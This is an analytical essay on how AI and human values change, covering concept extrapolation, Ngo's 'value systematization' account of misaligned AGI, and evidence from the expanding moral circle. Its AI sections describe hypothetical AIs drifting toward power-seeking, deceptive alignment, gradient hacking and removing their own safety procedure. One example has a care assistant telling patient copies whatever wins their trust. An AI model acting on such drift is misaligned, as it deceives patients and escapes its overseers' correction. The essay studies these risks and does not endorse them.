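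For AI systems, concept extrapolation is so far a design proposal. The standard CoinRun agent pursued the simpler reading of its goal rather than forming two readings and hesitating between them. Its behavior changed only when researchers added ACE. Armstrong told AXRP that an AI whose goals changed along with its world model would be solving part of the alignment problem "naturally", then corrected this to "artificially". The standard agent is not an example of value systematization either, because it learned from the beginning to go right and never had a collection of values to simplify.

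The researchers, not the agent, also decided when to run ACE. A reflective agent might be able to remove such a procedure from itself, and when Armstrong announced the CoinRun results, he listed this among the problems still to solve. Whether the agent kept the procedure would depend partly on how much it cared about preserving its old concepts and how much it preferred a simpler principle.

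## Value systematization as a path to misaligned AI, 2023

Armstrong wanted engineers to build AI systems that extend their concepts carefully. In *Value systematization*, published in October 2023, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that an AI built without such a method might come to treat its values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo thought this was the most plausible way for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can carry out tasks in a wide range of domains, to acquire goals that give it a reason to take power from people.

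### From beliefs to values

Ngo began with beliefs, which people systematize in the same way as values. Biologists had many separate facts about how animals behave, and evolutionary theory let them explain most of these behaviors as traits that increase genetic fitness. Physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. People also systematize beliefs on a small scale when they watch a confusing game and then learn the rules.

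One reader objected that general relativity is broader than Newton's mechanics but hardly simpler. Ngo replied that we should compare general relativity with Newton's mechanics plus an ad hoc adjustment for the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's laws get slightly wrong. But Ngo found it hard to say exactly what "simpler" means, and was considering a different standard, the ability to derive everything from a small set of premises. This standard is close to Beisbart and colleagues' measure of systematicity.

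Scientists balance simplicity against fit to their data. In Ngo's account, agents revising their values similarly balance simplicity against conservatism, which means preserving their existing values and goals. Utilitarians care far more about simplicity, and accept many conclusions that other people find repugnant. Ngo also gave examples that depart less from existing values, such as a person widening their moral circle. Someone with many separate concerns about people harming nature may become an environmentalist, and a child who wants to win games may grow into an adult who wants to achieve something on a large scale.

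Another example comes from moral foundations theory, which identifies five foundations of human morality, including concern about harm. Ngo suggested that many Westerners treat the other four as means to preventing harm. They are therefore less likely than other people to condemn an act that violates one of the four but hurts nobody, such as eating a dead person who had consented before dying.

Ngo warned against relying too much on such cases. People seem to systematize their morals more than their other preferences. They rarely look for a principle behind their taste in food, for example. AIs may systematize their values much less than people do.

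### What an AI's values might turn into

Ngo expected an AGI to start out with many values, all connected to what earned it reward in training. Ngo and colleagues had argued that a model is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently it coincides with reward. Many tasks require resources, for example, so training could reinforce acquiring resources as a goal. People would generally approve of some of these early values, such as honesty and obedience. They would approve of others, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools, only in certain contexts. They would disapprove of still others, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving trust, but reward them by mistake.

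An AI with this mixture would mostly behave acceptably, Ngo thought, because turning against its developers would conflict with many of its values at once. The danger is that the AI then systematizes the mixture in a way that leaves the good values with little influence. Ngo gave these possibilities, among others:

| Early values might include | The AI might systematize them to |
|---|---|
| Emotional connections with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
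| Curiosity, access to more tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence toward other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting |
| Obedience, appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |

Ngo counted two of the examples as helpful, presumably benevolence and doing what people would have wanted. But a benevolent care assistant might tell Marta's anxious copy a comforting lie.

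A reader thought it implausible that an AI would value power for its own sake. The more familiar argument is that an AI would seek power because power helps it achieve almost any goal, and the reader noted that human political movements have also wanted power as a means. Ngo replied that an AI's final goals are probably related to what training rewarded, which likely includes gathering resources and tools. People, too, seem to want success partly for its own sake. An AI would seek power whether it valued power as a means or for its own sake, but one that wanted power only to complete a task it could finish could give it up afterward.

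"Getting high reward" has a different problem, which is that it is a very simple value during training but has no clear meaning once training stops. Ngo therefore expected an AI that valued reward to keep systematizing until it reached a value that also applied outside training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had suggested that an AI might instead care about reward only if its current task would become part of its training data. Ngo thought this condition had too many unclear cases to last, for instance if developers were training several versions of the model at once. On this account, an agent may pass over a very simple value because its scope is too narrow.

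Ngo had no observed examples of AIs systematizing their values, or even of AIs systematizing their beliefs as scientists do. Ngo agreed in the post that the idea was very speculative, but still thought it improved on vaguer ideas in the debate, such as the idea that advanced AIs will become "coherent".

### How training or reasoning could cause the change

The closest thing to value systematization that Ngo could find in existing systems was grokking, in which a neural network seems to have finished learning its training examples and then, after much more training, becomes far better at new ones. Ngo summed up the process as "grokking values".

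*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers a mechanism. A network can contain one circuit that has memorized the training examples and another that applies a general rule. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters. With enough training examples, the general circuit tends to be more efficient. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a network's parameters during training, then strengthens the general circuit relative to the memorizing one. Below a critical number of examples, the general circuit is no longer more efficient.

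The analogy with values is incomplete. A network that groks addition gets its training examples right both before and after. The wellbeing principle, however, reversed 30 of the care assistant's 200 verdicts, and if those 30 cases were in the training data, training would penalize the principle. Training might still change why the assistant is honest, as long as honesty and wellbeing favored the same acts in every training case.

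Ngo suggested other pressures toward simplicity. If developers reward an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it starts a task, it may learn to favor intentions it can explain and justify quickly. Developers may also add methods that make models simpler, because these help models apply their skills to new tasks.

Other features of training favor conservatism. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network in small steps, so the network's values should change slowly. Earlier layers can also be harder to change this way, which may protect any values stored there. Developers may also slow the changes deliberately, since a model whose values often shifted would be unreliable. But Ngo noted that small changes to a network's parameters could greatly change its values. A model could keep nearly all its goals and change only which of them it pursues for their own sake.

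Later experiments show that training a model on insecure code or bad medical advice can make it harmful in unrelated conversations. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on other researchers' datasets of this kind. The harm was weaker the further a question was from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This counts against the idea that such models have adopted a single harmful value that applies everywhere.

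The model might also take part in the change. It could reason about how to balance its goals in a new kind of case, and further training could then build its conclusion into its parameters. It could also choose a new value and try to make training instill it, which is a form of what alignment researchers call gradient hacking. A reader asked whether this would require a model to understand its own network far better than people currently can. Ngo agreed that it would in general, but thought a crude version might not. He gave the example of a person who decides to think about strawberries all day and whose values will probably come to have more to do with strawberries as a result.

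Another reader accepted the account for training but not for reflection, arguing that an AI that suddenly gained the ability to modify itself might follow idiosyncratic considerations, with none of the safeguards people have. Ngo asked why a good description of how people's values change when they reflect shouldn't also apply to AIs.

One small test gives mixed evidence. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could stop at any time. In some runs, the only instruction was to create a "better" version of itself, by its own definition. In one of these runs, xAI's Grok-4 expanded its prompt from a single 78-word sentence to a 212-word list of values. It kept adding items such as sustainability and privacy, which is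 the opposite of systematizing. When Stroganov asked the models to make themselves happier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote final prompts as short as eight words. But a short prompt does not mean that a model has few values, because rewriting the prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training.

### The care assistant finds a different principle

Suppose training gave the care assistant a fifth value, appearing trustworthy, because families rated it highly whenever it seemed reliable. Its values could then change as follows.

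1. On the ordinary ward the five values nearly always agree, and the assistant has no reason to examine them.
2. Marta's copies disagree about the operation. The assistant's values conflict, and "refusal" no longer has a clear meaning, so it looks for something that its values have in common.
3. It finds two candidates. "Promote the wellbeing of everyone affected" covers its four original values but not the fifth. "Get people to rely on me" covers all five, because patients rely on an assistant that tells the truth, treats their pain, accepts their refusals and keeps its word.
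4. It adopts the second. Both principles are short, and this one accounts for more of its existing values.
5. The hospital uses records of the assistant's reasoning to train the next version, which has the new value from the start.

The assistant doesn't need to calculate how every remark will affect people's reliance on it. Ngo pointed out that an agent with a broad value can work out useful rules once and then follow them by default, as utilitarians usually do with honesty. Less systematic values can be slower to apply, as when religious scholars debate endlessly how an old rule applies to modern life. The assistant therefore keeps behaving much as before on the ward. But if it expects that Marta's copies will never compare what it told them, it may tell each one whatever will make that copy trust it most.

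In deceptive alignment, an AI behaves well so that it can later pursue other goals. Ngo argued that systematization could lead to this gradually. He compared such an AI to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning the election. Before Marta arrived, the assistant had no hidden goal that a test could have found.

### Value concretization

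Ngo also described an opposite process, value concretization, in which an agent's values become narrower. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and developers train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money now gets it as much reward as valuing resources in general. If "acquire money" is also simpler for the AI to represent, it may lose the broader value. Similarly, someone who starts out wanting to do good in general may come to care mainly about one cause.

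Further training might move a model back toward ordinary values. The assistant that wants people to rely on it has to work out, or remember, that honesty serves this goal. An assistant that simply values honesty would earn the same reward on the ordinary ward without that step. If the goal of being relied on rarely changes what the assistant does, further training may remove that goal and leave the honesty. Ngo thought this might constantly counteract misalignment, perhaps by pruning circuits the network no longer uses.

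However, the force depends on further training in situations where the ordinary value does as well as the hidden one, so it would stop if developers stopped training the model. It might also fail to remove a broad value that the model was using all the time.

Concretization could even remove a good value. Ngo imagined an AI that systematizes all but one of its values. The one left over then accounts for much of the remaining complexity, so the AI can become much simpler by discarding it. The care assistant might lose its respect for refusals this way if it had brought honesty, pain relief and keeping promises under the principle of wellbeing.

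### Why replace a value one still holds?

Thane Ruthenis, who had once sketched nearly the same model and then abandoned it, raised the most sustained objection in the comments on *Value systematization*. Ruthenis asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W instead. W might summarize the other three neatly, but the agent cares about X, Y and Z. It could use W as a shortcut for quick decisions, but it would still check from time to time that W led to X, Y and Z.

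Ruthenis also doubted that training explained the human cases. People seem to systematize their values when they do moral philosophy, which is very different from gradient descent. That is a good reason not to infer the effects of training from how philosophers reason, but it doesn't rule out that training simplifies values in its own way.

On Ruthenis's alternative account, agents model the world at several levels, such as people, social groups and countries. When an agent reasons at a higher level, it translates its values upward. If *h* is a high-level state and *l* stands for the low-level states it might contain, the translated value is

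*u*′(*h*) = E[*u*(*l*) | *h*]

The agent values the high-level state at the average value of the outcomes it expects from it. If the care assistant cares about two patients, it might assign a value of 1 to each being free of pain. If each patient has a 90 percent chance of being free of pain on a well-staffed ward and a 60 percent chance on a short-staffed one, good staffing is worth 1.8 and poor staffing 1.2, so the assistant has a reason to campaign for more nurses. But if both patients moved to another hospital, an ideal agent would stop caring about staffing at this one. Ruthenis thought people often fail to do this because they forget that the higher-level value was only a means. They may drift from rules about particular acts to utilitarianism in the same way.

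Ngo agreed that an agent with a perfect model of the world would keep its higher-level values as means. For other agents, Ngo argued, a higher-level concept can change the lower-level ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with religious beliefs, that organisms were well fitted to their environments. Darwin's theory showed that this idea had not fully made sense. In the same way, a person who values both honesty and kindness may not have settled what counts as a lie or what to do when the two conflict. The person can keep both values and accept these gaps, or adopt a simpler value that fills the gaps and changes what honesty and kindness require.

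Ruthenis replied that people do act when their values conflict, so we can describe them as adding up two scores for each option and choosing the option with the higher total. Ngo answered that this only replaces the original problem with the problem of how to set the scores. For example, when the care assistant faces a case where only honesty matters, multiplying all its honesty scores by ten would not change its decision. A thousand such cases would therefore not settle whether honesty or comfort should win when Marta's anxious copy asks about the other.

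### The gear and the piston

To set aside the complications of human values, Ruthenis imagined an agent that wants a particular gear to turn once a minute. The agent then learns what the gear does in the larger machine. Its knowledge of how the gear itself moves was already correct, so why would it start to want something else? Ngo offered some ways in which it might:

- As the gear wears down, the agent may have to decide what counts as the same gear.
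- If it learns about relativity, it will find that "turning" and "a minute" depend on the observer's frame of reference.
- It may realize that it cared about whichever gear drives the piston, and that this is a different gear from the one it had in mind.

Ruthenis classed the problems of wear and relativity as ontological crises, but thought the piston case looked like a plain mistake. If someone is about to send money to a friend and notices that the account number is a stranger's, they correct the number without changing how they feel about the friend.

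Ngo then changed the example to a gear that repairs itself by constantly exchanging atoms. There may be no clear line between this gear and another, but "the gear that moves the piston" is still simple to define. An agent that switched to this definition would not mind if someone replaced the gear with a copy. Ruthenis suggested that such an agent had only discovered what it valued all along, which is possible if it cannot inspect its own values directly.

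Ruthenis is right that an agent with a well-defined value and an accurate model has no reason to change that value just because it learns about a higher level. But few values are that well defined, as Ngo argues, and AI systems will have incomplete models for a long time. The gear's owner also has little reason to care whether the agent changed its value or discovered it, because either way the agent will now accept a substitute for the gear.

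But in Ngo's gear examples, the agent starts with one value, finds its definition inadequate and looks for a better one. This is much closer to concept extrapolation than to value systematization, in which several values become one. The examples lead to value systematization only if the agent also wants its values to be simple, as Ngo thought most agents strongly do. Ruthenis answered that the preference for simplicity would have to be strong enough to overpower the values it replaced, and pointed out that "the simplest values are no values".

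### Exceptions, and minds with no special step

Another reader proposed that when two rules conflict, the agent can add a special case that specifies which rule applies in that situation, without adopting a new principle. Chess players seem to learn this way. Beginners memorize how much each piece is worth, then learn that its worth depends on the position, and eventually know so many exceptions that the original rules hardly matter. The care assistant could likewise decide that Marta's earlier refusal stands while her copies disagree, and record this as part of what "refusal" means.

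An agent that did this would make its values both more definite and more complicated, which weakens Ngo's argument that filling the gaps in one's values requires simplifying them. A second reader replied that all the exceptions in chess serve a single aim, which is to win. The first reader thought the learning would work the same way if the feedback were only a sense that one choice had turned out better. That may be true, but a chess player can try thousands of positions and see who wins, whereas the assistant may meet one pair of copies and never find out whether it chose well. Each exception also settles only cases like the one that prompted it, so the process could become very slow, like the debates Ngo mentions among scholars over every application of an old rule.

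Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, doubted that systematization is a special process. In Kulveit's view, the brain has many levels, from concrete sensations to abstract beliefs, and each constantly adjusts to reduce its errors in predicting the levels above and below. For example, a person who feels cold comes to have a general goal of staying warm and more specific goals about clothes. Kulveit thought it more useful to ask how brains keep this hierarchy mostly stable.

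Ngo accepted that something like this happens and called it low-level systematization, comparing it to forming the concept of a cat after seeing a dozen cats. But some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence, and Ngo thought a process everyone shares could not explain the difference. Kulveit replied that much of the difference might come from applying the same process to language. Kulveit added that today's AI systems seem closer to this intuitive kind of thinking than to philosophical argument.

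Kulveit also suspected that many self-described utilitarians have not systematized their values, and that they seemed more like people in whom a somewhat confused verbal part of the mind fights with the other parts and sometimes suppresses them. A reader agreed, comparing a person's stated principle to a map that can be wrong about the territory. An AI system's stated principles may also be inaccurate. In one of the runs that Stroganov studied, GPT-4o rewrote its prompt through about a hundred versions. Stroganov compared answers from before and after 20 of the changes made across GPT-4o's runs, and a judge could not reliably prefer either answer in any comparison.

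Writing as ricraz in *ricraz's shortform*, Ngo later described something closer to Kulveit's picture. Ngo suggested that ordinary moral motives, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into a utilitarian "subagent", a part of the mind that pursues its own goals. A simple principle could then have a lot of influence without replacing everything else. In the exchange with Kulveit, Ngo said that people should neither fully systematize their values nor fully conserve them, and that working out how much to systematize would require a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet.

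## The expanding moral circle as a test of the two accounts

Ngo and Armstrong both use the expanding moral circle to support their accounts. A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests they count for their own sake, and many societies seem to have widened theirs over the past few centuries. In *Value systematization*, Ngo lists a far wider moral circle among his examples, and adds that moving from caring about one's own welfare to caring about other people's is in some sense the whole foundation of morality. Armstrong told AXRP that one of his favorite examples of successful extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The two accounts cannot both be right about every such change, and one way to test them is to check which beings people have included and which they have excluded.

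### Lecky's virtues and Singer's principle

In *History of European Morals*, the historian Lecky (1869) described benevolence as a circle that takes in first the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. Lecky believed that people perceive right and wrong by intuition, so he had to explain why the best Romans saw nothing wrong with gladiatorial shows. He replied that different ages share "a unity of tendency", not a single standard. The Romans' standard of humanity was very low, he argued, but they still recognized humanity as a virtue and cruelty as a vice. Lecky also refused to reduce all virtue to usefulness. His view is close to concept extrapolation, because benevolence reaches further over time while truthfulness and justice remain separate virtues.

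Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, gave the main role to reasoning from a principle. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who defend their conduct to their group must give some reason other than that it benefits them. Within the group, then, each person's interests count equally.
2. They can go on to ask why their own society's interests should count for more than another's. "Because it is my society" is the kind of answer they have already rejected.
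3. The same reasoning rules out favoring one's own species, which Singer considers as arbitrary a boundary as race.
4. The process stops at sentience, the ability to feel. When Singer imagined being a tree that someone chops down, the exercise yielded "a perfect blank", so there was nothing to take into account.

Singer concluded that the moral circle should include most animals, but was unsure about oysters. Equal consideration applies only to similar interests. A mouse's interest in avoiding pain matters as much as a person's, but a mouse has no plans or education to protect. Someone has systematized their values if they accept this argument's full implications and come to treat love of family as a special case of concern for all sentient beings.

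The second step is the most open to doubt. Singer accepts that people have special duties to their relatives, as long as everyone else may favor their own relatives to the same degree. A nationalist could likewise say that every nation may put its own citizens first. That rule is consistent and applies to everyone equally, but it doesn't expand the moral circle. To expand it, Singer needs people to care about treating similar interests alike, and not only about being consistent.

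### Where the predictions differ

Suppose an agent adopts the principle that every being that can feel counts morally. It should then include all the beings it believes can feel, regardless of the order in which it met them. It should leave a being out only because it doubts that the being can feel. Resemblance to humans should matter only as evidence of feeling.

An agent that extends its concern by similarity starts from clear cases, such as its family, and asks whether a new being is enough like them. It will probably include chimpanzees before crabs. If it has lived with dogs, it may include them and leave out pigs, even if it thinks that both feel pain equally. An agent that grew up with pigs might do the opposite.

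Beings that people know can feel but leave out anyway are more useful for telling these agents apart than how quickly or how far the moral circle expands. The principled agent would admit octopuses late if it found out late that they can feel, and people often accept a principle long before they act on it. A careful extrapolator might also include every sentient being in the end, so a wide circle does not favor either account by itself.

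### From "all men are created equal" to votes for women

Armstrong admits that votes for women contradicted what the American founders wrote and intended in 1776, perhaps hugely, but sees a relatively straight line from one to the other. The path was not entirely straight. New Jersey let women with enough property vote from 1776, then restricted the vote to white men in 1807. In 1848, campaigners at Seneca Falls, New York, changed the Declaration of Independence's "all men are created equal" to "all men and women are created equal". The US Constitution barred states from denying the vote because of race in 1870, but did not bar them from denying it because of sex until 1920.

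Extension by similarity predicts this gradual and uneven progress. But we would also expect it from a large society whose members disagree, even if many of them reason from principles. A campaigner in 1848 may have applied equality to everyone at once, though other people still had not done so when she died.

The example is not a clean case of extrapolation either. Armstrong's formalism requires an extended goal to agree with the old goal on every case the old one already settled. The founders held that women should generally not vote, and the campaigners reversed that verdict. We can call this an extrapolation only if we treat the old verdict as a mistake about equality, which is how a systematizing agent treats the exceptions it drops. But the campaigners could keep caring about equality for its own sake, as an extrapolating agent would, without replacing it with a simpler value that explained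 it.

### How people rank other beings

Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, built a scale to measure the size of people's moral circles. Participants place 30 kinds of being or thing in one of four zones, from an inner circle that deserves the highest moral concern (3 points) to an area outside the moral boundary (0 points). The 30 items form ten groups of three, so each group can score up to 9. In the first of six studies, 117 American adults gave these average scores:

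| Group | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Family and friends | 8.90 |
| In-group | 6.40 |
| Revered people | 5.39 |
| Stigmatized people | 5.35 |
| Out-group | 4.52 |
| Highly sentient animals | 3.85 |
| Environment | 3.53 |
| Less sentient animals | 2.64 |
| Plants | 2.52 |
| Villains | 1.10 |

Sentience cannot explain this order. Villains can feel pain, yet participants ranked them below plants, and they ranked the environment above less sentient animals. The researchers excluded anyone who scored villains above family or in-group members, because they judged that such people were not taking the task seriously, but this rule would not have removed someone who put every human in the same zone. Participants may have thought that villains deserve less concern, but that would mean they care about what others deserve as well as what others can feel.

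People's concern also expanded in more than one direction. Those who showed more concern for out-groups tended to show more for stigmatized people (a correlation of 0.66). Concern for out-groups correlated less with concern for highly sentient animals (0.36) and for the environment (0.15), while concern for less sentient animals correlated strongly with concern for plants (0.66). This pattern looks more like people extending their concern by similarity, separately among humans and within nature, than like people applying a single principle. Some participants may still have systematized one part of their values, like the environmentalist in Ngo's example.

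Perceived sentience does make some difference. In another of the studies, 91 people rated how much fear and pain each of the 30 items could feel. Those who attributed more feeling to the items overall had wider moral circles, but the correlation was 0.30, so perceived feeling accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in circle size. Because this result compares different people, it doesn't show how closely any one person's ranking of the items followed perceived sentience.

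The scores also predict behavior, at least in a small way. Crimston and colleagues invited 89 students to write in support of legal personhood for Tommy, a captive chimpanzee. Each extra point on the 90-point scale raised a student's odds of writing by about 6 percent.

Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, have evidence against a reply that a defender of Singer could make, that people accept an impartial principle but find it hard to live up to. They asked 131 Americans to divide 100 "moral units" among 16 groups, from immediate family to all things in existence. Conservatives tended to give a larger share to humans, while liberals divided their units more evenly between humans and nonhumans. Everyone did the task twice, once to describe their daily lives and once to show how a person should ideally divide the units. The researchers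 found no meaningful difference between the two, so most participants apparently did not regard their partiality as a failing.

Waytz and colleagues then let 263 people hand out as many units of moral concern as they liked. Conservatives still gave humans a slightly larger share (a correlation of 0.14), but ideology did not predict the total. This suggests that people with wider circles may distribute their concern differently without having more of it. But the evidence is weak because totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³ units.

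A survey question about AI can specify that the AI is sentient. When the Sentience Institute, an American research group, surveyed US adults in 2023, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Those who did not support them could not base their answer on doubts about whether such an AI can feel. Some may still have wanted to protect it in other ways, since a being can count morally without having legal rights.

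All these surveys compare different people at a single point in time. None followed anyone whose moral circle grew through reflection, which is the change Ngo and Armstrong are trying to describe.

### Octopuses, crabs and an elephant

Governments sometimes state their reasons for including a group of animals. In 2021 the British government was preparing an animal welfare law that covered only vertebrates, and it commissioned researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) to examine two groups of invertebrates, cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid) and decapods (such as crabs and lobsters). LSE's *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021) defines sentience as the capacity to have feelings, including pain, pleasure, hunger and warmth, and draws on more than 300 studies.

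The reviewers assessed animals against eight neural and behavioral criteria for sentience. In *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, an updated assessment, squid satisfy five of the criteria with high or very high confidence and nautiluses only one. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* reports five for true crabs and three for lobsters and crayfish. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* explains that the reviewers found no clear evidence that any cephalopod or decapod fails any of the criteria, so a low count did not mean that an animal had failed. Scientists had studied octopuses and true crabs for years but had barely looked at shrimps. The reviewers therefore advised the government to treat every cephalopod and decapod as sentient.

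LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reports that the government agreed on the day the findings came out. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act became law in 2022. A notice of the *Review* reports that Lord Goldsmith, the minister responsible, reasoned that these animals can feel pain and that it was "therefore" only right to cover them.

This comes close to what a principle of sentience predicts. The government applied a stated test and included two large groups of animals together, including many that do not look or behave much like humans. Nautiluses were included partly because they are related to octopuses, but an agent following a principle can also use similarity as evidence about which animals feel. The government's limited attention is harder to reconcile with a principle. It had asked about only two groups, so insects were left out without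 failing the test, although ministers may add other invertebrates later.

The Act also gives these animals modest standing. It set up a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals' welfare, but people may still catch and eat crabs. Parliament added crabs' welfare to what ministers should consider, without deciding that a crab's pain matters as much as similar pain in a person.

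In the same year, New York's highest court refused to extend habeas corpus, a legal procedure for challenging unlawful confinement, to an elephant named Happy. The Nonhuman Rights Project, the organization behind the campaign for Tommy, wanted the Bronx Zoo to release Happy to a sanctuary. It argued that an autonomous being with a complex mind has a right to liberty. The court ruled against it by five votes to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion, but held that habeas corpus protects only humans. One of the dissenting judges, Rowan Wilson, cited earlier cases in which courts had used the procedure to free enslaved people when the law still treated them as property.

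The majority ruled against Happy without disputing her intelligence. It also worried that a ruling in her favor would disrupt farming and medical research, which suggests that a principle can put people off because it would include so many beings at once. However, judges have to apply existing law and may prefer to leave large changes to legislators, so we can infer little from the decision about what these judges themselves valued.

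### Circles that shrink

Both accounts have trouble if the circle has not been expanding. In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern argues that people who believe in moral progress count the beings that have entered the circle and define away those that have left it. Gods and ancestors once had a large place in it. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that its chaplains and choir would pray for his soul forever, and the college now offers two such prayers a year. Some kinds of animals that were once sacred are now raised on factory farms. The US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008. Some practices have come and gone repeatedly. Parts of northern Europe adopted judicial torture under Roman rule, gave it up, brought it back when governments revived Roman law, and later abandoned it again. Gwern asks whether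 we should call this a shifting circle.

These losses bear on the two accounts differently. People who stop believing in a god have changed their ontology, and may care about the same kinds of being as before. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's similar point that it is no moral advance to stop executing witches if one has merely stopped believing they exist. If people followed a principle of sentience, we would expect the dead to lose their place, assuming they feel nothing, whereas an agent that gives great weight to its old values would be slower to abandon its duties to them. The principle has more trouble explaining the loss of concern for prisoners, because everyone knows that they can suffer. The return of torture counts against the view that reflection steadily pushes people in one direction.

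Reflection may not be the main cause of the widening either. Singer discusses Karl Marx's view that each new ruling class has to present its own interests as everyone's to win power. Singer also quotes the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who noticed that broad moral claims gain power over narrow ones. Myrdal thought people regularly appeal to claims about all human beings because every group in society shares them, though Singer adds that this was not always so. Both mechanisms could widen the circle even if nobody reasoned carefully about ethics. Activists may also have caused much of the widening, as they did in winning votes for women, although they also rely on arguments that other people find convincing.

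Wealth and safety may also have expanded the moral circle. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, and Gwern suggests this is because traitors no longer threaten the country very much. Crimston and colleagues propose that people turn their concern to more distant beings once their own needs are met, and cite an experiment in which meat-eaters attributed less moral value to a cow when they were about to eat beef. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022) compares 36 countries and finds smaller moral circles where people trust each other less, see society as breaking down, or perceive more economic inequality.

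Such comparisons cannot establish causation. These explanations also do not rule out reflection, since people who feel safe may be more willing to accept an argument like Singer's. But if security caused most of the expansion, the history of the moral circle is only weak evidence about how reflective agents revise their values.

### A wider circle with the same values

Extension by similarity describes most people in these surveys better than a single principle does, though a principle did guide the British decision on crabs and octopuses. But an agent can widen its circle because of a principle without ending up with fewer values.

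Suppose the hospital kitchen keeps live crabs, and the care assistant learns that crabs can feel pain. Its value of relieving pain now applies to them. It cannot lie to a crab or make a promise to a crab's family, so its values about honesty and promises don't apply. It also has to work out whether a crab struggling to leave a pot is refusing, and so whether its value of respecting refusals applies. The assistant keeps all four values but now has to draw more distinctions when applying them.

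The assistant's concern for pain has become broader, but a broad goal can still be bounded rather than maximized. Suppose one patient has a pain of 6 on a ten-point scale, 200 crabs each have a mild discomfort of 0.1, and the assistant only has time to help either the patient or the crabs. If it wants to minimize total pain, it will help the crabs, because their discomfort adds up to 20. If it aims to keep every individual's pain below 3, it will help the patient. Both versions of the assistant count the crabs for their own sake, and they have the same moral circle. If the kitchen bought 10,000 more crabs in the same mild discomfort, the minimizing assistant would have even more reason to leave the patient in pain, but the other assistant would still help the patient.

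## Whether a preference for simple principles is itself just one more value

Most people in the surveys of the moral circle did not rank other beings by a single principle. Utilitarians hold to one and give up judgments that conflict with it. If they do this only because they like simple principles, an agent without that preference has no reason to do the same. Ruthenis similarly argued against Ngo that a drive to systematize would itself have to be a strong value.

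Wei Dai asked in 2011 why people accept moral philosophies that do not fit all of their existing values. Dai suggested that they follow a rule of thumb: if many related intuitions fit a pattern and a few do not, the exceptions are probably mistakes. The rule works well for judging sizes. People's guesses about which of two shapes is bigger mostly agree with the shapes' areas, and someone who learns what area is will sensibly correct the guesses that don't.

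But Dai found it suspicious that people who apply the same rule to ethics can end up as far apart as utilitarians and egoists. They may have started with different intuitions, or with the same ones but met the philosophies in a different order. Someone who accepts the first philosophy that fits well enough may then lose the intuitions that would have supported another.

### Why people might simplify

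Dai returned to the question in a comment on *Value systematization* and offered four explanations, though he wasn't sure how any of them applied to AI. One is that people want to reason explicitly about their values, which requires putting them into words or symbols, and people can only handle so many at once. This gives an agent a practical reason to simplify, but one that weakens as the agent's capacity grows. A care assistant that can consult all 200 of its verdicts in a moment has little need to summarize them.

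Dai also suggested two social explanations. Moral philosophers may be competing for status, which is awarded for simple theories and for theories that match many intuitions. Other people compete to show that they hold locally popular values, which is easier if the values are simple enough for others to recognize. Nguyen, in *Value Capture*, describes a related process. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number such as a step count or a citation rate, and that version comes to dominate their practical reasoning. Nguyen thinks simplified values have an advantage in private reasoning and in justifying oneself to others. If the hospital graded the care assistant on patient satisfaction, the score could come to dominate its reasoning even if it summarized the assistant's four values badly.

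Finally, people may be carrying over a habit from science, where simple theories have worked well, to values, where they may not. Another of Ngo's readers made the same suggestion and cited the writer David Chapman, who regards religious fundamentalism as fairly recent. On this view, secular people began to systematize their values, and religions then had to do the same. An AI system that learned from scientific and philosophical writing might also come to prefer simple principles, but only because it had copied a human custom.

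### Truth, convenience, fairness and taste

A preference for simple principles would make sense if there were moral facts to discover. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* gives a probabilistic argument for this. Suppose there are *n* possible moral duties, and each may or may not be real. That leaves 2ⁿ possible moralities, or 128 for a list of seven duties like Ross's. Suppose instead that a single feature makes every wrong act wrong. If there are ten candidates for this feature, there are only ten possible moralities. If each theory spreads its probability evenly, and one possibility under each matches what we believe, then our beliefs had a probability of 1/128 under the theory with many duties and 1/10 under the unified theory. Our beliefs therefore favor the unified theory by a factor of about 13.

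The calculation gives every duty a 50% chance of being true, which Ross would reject, since he thought each of his duties was self-evident. It also assumes that both theories fit our beliefs equally well, but simple theories often fit them less well.

Without moral facts, this argument is not available, and Zhao considers three substitutes:

- Convenience. A simple theory might be easier to use. But people judge most everyday cases without effort, while a utilitarian may have to work out the consequences of many different acts.
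- Fairness. The philosopher Shelly Kagan rejects "dangling distinctions", which no more general distinction explains, such as a slaveholder's distinction by skin color. Zhao replies that most people still accept the difference between friends and strangers after noticing that it dangles. Kagan's own theory also ends with one, between producing the most good and producing less.
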